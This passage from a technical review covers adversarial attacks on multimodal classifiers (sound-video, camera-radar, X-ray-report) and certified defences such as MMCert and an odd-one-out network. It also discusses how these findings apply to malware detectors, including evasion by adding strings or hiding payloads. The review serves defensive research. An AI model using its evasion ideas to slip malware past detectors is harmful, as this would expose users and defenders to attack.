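L is how far the correct answer leads the next-best answer. Each s is the sensitivity to one input, equal to that input's weight multiplied by how fast its evidence can change. If an attacker alters only the first input, the limit becomes L / s₁.

Suppose the lead is 6 and the sensitivities are 3 and 1. The limit is 6 / 3 = 2 for the first input and 6 / 1 = 6 for the second. For both together it is 6 / √10, or about 1.9, only slightly below the limit for the first input alone. When a model relies on a fragile input, attacking that input alone is therefore almost as effective as attacking every input. The Windows hybrid had this pattern in 2017, when altering only its strings did most of the damage that altering both views did.

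Yang, Wei and colleagues found that a model that classifies events from sound and video relied much more on the sound. Its accuracy was 64.3% on clean data, 61.6% after an attack on the video and 11.0% after an attack on the sound. Removing the sound left accuracy at 23.0%, so misleading sound did more harm than no sound. Their remedy first strengthens the evidence from the weaker input, then adjusts the model's weights to raise the lower limit on its robustness. This raised accuracy to 32.7% under the sound attack and to 75.8% on clean data. Adding adversarial training raised accuracy under the sound attack to 46.4%, still far below the 69.8% under the video attack.

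An attacker who alters every input can also exploit the model's greater sensitivity to some of them. In *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues distributed a fixed amount of change across a sentiment model's inputs, with more on the most sensitive ones. This lowered one adversarially trained model's accuracy to 53.6%, compared with 61.7% when the change was spread evenly. Adding a training penalty on sensitivity raised these accuracies to 58.2% and 65.6%. Training against attacks on only the weakest input worked less well than the penalty. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that training against attacks on one channel can make a model easier to attack through others.

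Zhang and colleagues altered the model's internal features, not the recordings, and robustness to that kind of attack may not carry over to attacks on the inputs. One variant of their penalty scored 72.8% under the feature attack, better than the version they recommend. When they attacked the inputs directly, that variant scored 2.8% and the recommended version 53.7%.

### Training on disagreement between inputs

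The remedy of Yang, Lin and colleagues tries to identify the altered input by comparing it with the others. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary fused model on clean data, then freeze the parts that turn each input into features.
2. During further training, alter one input at a time, choosing the changes to fool the model in its current state.
3. Train an additional network, the odd-one-out network, on the features of all the inputs. With three inputs it gives four probabilities: one for each input being the altered one, and one for none of them.
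4. Build four small fusion networks. Three of them each leave out a different input, and the fourth uses everything.
5. Multiply each fusion network's output by the matching probability and add up the results.
6. Train the odd-one-out network and the fusion networks together to spot the altered input and to answer correctly with and without an alteration.

If the odd-one-out network gives the camera a 0.9 probability of being the odd one out, the fusion network that ignores the camera supplies 90% of the result. The camera still influences the other 10%, so the defence is only as good as the odd-one-out network's ability to identify the altered input. Replacing that network with one that guessed at random reduced accuracy on altered kitchen videos to zero.

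DMLDroid's gates and dynamic weights, by contrast, score each view using only that view, and they were trained without altered apps. Yang, Lin and colleagues also tested gates trained on altered inputs. The next table shows accuracy in naming kitchen actions when only the images were altered. In the transferred attack, the researchers altered the images to fool a separate images-only model, then gave them to the fused models.

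| Model | No attack | Adaptive attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Kim and Ghosh's method, adapted | 30.5 | 6.6 | 21.1 |
| Gates trained on altered inputs | 30.6 | 6.2 | 22.7 |
| Odd-one-out | 31.4 | 16.8 | 24.5 |
| Model without images | | 21.9 | 21.9 |

The model using ordinary concatenation failed even against the transferred attack, so an attacker could defeat it without knowing how it combined its inputs. All three defended models withstood that attack, and two scored higher than the model without images. The adaptive attack cut the gated model's accuracy to about a quarter of what it was under the transferred attack.

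DMLDroid's best result also came from a transferred attack. The kitchen results show that a model can score high under a transferred attack and still lose a lot under an adaptive one, but they don't show that DMLDroid would lose as much.

On the street task, the odd-one-out model scored between 85.1 and 89.8 for cars under adaptive attack, compared with between 1.6 and 14.3 for concatenation. On film reviews, it scored between 66.1% and 73.2%. Clean performance fell on the street task, from 93.5 to 90.6 for cars, 81.5 to 79.9 for pedestrians and 87.7 to 85.4 for cyclists. It rose slightly on the other two tasks. The extra training took little compute for the street model, because it updated only 6.8 million parameters and left about 201 million frozen.

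The odd-one-out network relies on the inputs having information in common. On the street task, where all three inputs describe the same objects, it picked the right answer at least 93% of the time. On kitchen videos, where sound and motion often carry different information, it recognised unaltered clips as unaltered only 67% of the time. It also needs at least three inputs with no more than one altered, and the researchers left attacks on several inputs to future work.

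### What a certificate guarantees

Defences that pass one adaptive test may fail a stronger one. A certified defence avoids this by proving that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. The formula above gives such a limit for one type of model, but it requires knowing how fast each input's evidence can change, which is hard to compute for a large network.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, presented what they call the first certified defence for multimodal models. It needs no knowledge of a network's internals. For a clip in which an actor expresses an emotion, it works like this:

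1. Pick 5 of the clip's 108 video frames and 1,000 of its 79,380 audio frames at random, and hide the rest.
2. Ask the model to name the emotion from that sample.
3. Repeat with 100 random samples and return the most common answer.

The guarantee comes from the samples that contain no altered frames. Suppose an attacker alters 8 frames of video and 8 of audio. By the formula in *MMCert*, about 68% of the video samples and about 90% of the audio samples are clean, so both are clean in about 61% of cases (0.68 × 0.90). The attacker can influence only the other 39%. At worst, the leading answer loses 39 percentage points and its nearest rival gains 39, so no such attack can overturn a lead of more than 78 points.

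At that level of change, MMCert guaranteed correct answers for more than 40% of the test clips. An older certified method, which draws its samples from all the frames in one pool, guaranteed none. With 10 altered frames in each input, MMCert also guaranteed none, partly because it used too few samples. A guarantee at that level requires a lead of about 93 points, which 100 samples can't establish even when they all agree. More samples would extend the guarantee but require running the model more often.

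The guarantee covers attacks on every input at once, which the odd-one-out method does not. But it holds only for a limited number of altered frames, such as 8 of 79,380 audio frames, or about 0.01% of the recording. It does not cover faint changes spread over a whole recording or image, like those of Yang, Lin and colleagues. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, finds that certificates for today's large models mostly apply to single components, such as the part that processes images, and that certifying the fusion step end to end remains difficult.

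### Later experiments

In *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) were more favourable to fusion, concluding that combining images and text makes a model more resilient. They trained models to separate normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones using the images and the written reports, and compared three kinds of fusion. Joint training concatenates the features, a learned vote trains a small layer on the outputs of separate models, and a plain sum gives those outputs equal weight. The table shows F1 scores.

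| Attack | Joint training | Learned vote | Plain sum | Attacked input alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 93.7 | 91.9 | |
| Slight changes to the X-rays | 90.5 | 92.3 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| Synonyms in the report | 49.6 | 33.0 | 57.2 | 37.3 |
| Half the report's words deleted | 79.9 | 79.7 | 80.7 | 81.1 |
| X-ray changes and synonyms | 12.5 | 31.3 | 0.7 | |

Fusion helped greatly when the attack changed the X-rays, but only if the weights were learned in training. This is probably because the models relied mainly on the reports, which include the radiologist's impression and therefore often nearly give the answer. When synonyms changed the report, the learned vote did worse than the text model alone, even though its X-rays were intact. The plain sum did best against synonyms and worst against altered X-rays. These results fit the theory of preference better than they fit a general benefit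 from fusion.

The synonym attack was also unrealistic in places. One altered report contains the phrase "Pleural infinite are unmortgaged", which any doctor would notice.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues attacked one sensor at a time in five driving models in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026). Moderate changes to the camera images, such as blur, severely damaged both object detection and distance estimates. Changes to the radar data did much less damage, especially to object detection. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' heavy reliance on detailed camera features and to the filters the models apply to sparse radar readings. The changes were not adaptive, so the radar results don't show that the models would resist a stronger attack. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking the sensors against each other, but did not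 build or test such a check.

There are few adaptive tests of defences that rely on agreement between inputs. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) reports one for a related problem, finding poisoned examples in a training set of images and captions. The detector looks for images that don't fit their captions. It separated clean from poisoned pairs with an AUC of 0.987, and three attacks designed against it lowered that by 0.029 to 0.048. The researchers suspect that it remained effective because it compares the pairs in a separate model's representation, which the attackers had not targeted. Screening training data is a different task from resisting evasion, so this is only indirect support for defences such as the odd-one-out network.

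### What carries over to malware

As with the image, sensor and text models, a malware detector that learns to combine several inputs from clean data can let one altered input override the rest. This happened to varying degrees in the Windows hybrid, the networks trained on Drebin's features and four of DMLDroid's five fusion methods. The malware detectors failed less completely than the kitchen model, which scored zero. This is probably in part because the malware researchers could only add calls and strings, or aimed their changes at a different model.

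The measures of attack size don't transfer as easily. An image attack can change every pixel by an amount too small to notice, but an app either requests a permission or doesn't, so a limit on the distance between two images is of little use for comparing two programs. MMCert limits the number of altered elements, which suits program features better, but a limit of 8 or 10 is small compared with the 100 additions that Herzog and colleagues allowed their attackers. A monotone detector's guarantee covers any number of additions but no removals.

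An attacker must also keep the program working, which rules out many edits that would be possible in an image. But people rarely look at a program's bytes, so the attacker can add a large amount of harmless content that would be obvious in a photograph.

The assumption that one input changes at a time fits sensors better than programs. A camera and a LIDAR are separate devices, so a fault in one doesn't affect the other's readings. DMLDroid's image and API views both come from the app's code, and hiding a payload defeated all of PEberus's static components at once. The odd-one-out network needs most of its inputs to be unaltered, and three views derived from one file may not meet that condition.

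Views of a program can also disagree when nobody has tampered with it. Many harmless apps request permissions that their code never uses, whereas a camera and a LIDAR pointed at the same truck should both detect it. The weaker results on kitchen videos suggest that a model trained to compare loosely related views would often flag unaltered files.

Malware detection has an advantage over these tasks because an evasion attack only pushes the verdict towards benign. An any-vote, which flags a file if any view looks malicious, can therefore guard against a change in one view. A model that must choose among hundreds of actions has no equivalent safe answer. The fusion studies on images, sensors and text don't help much in estimating how many false alarms an any-vote would add, because they measure accuracy, F1 or average precision without holding false positives to a limit such as 1%.
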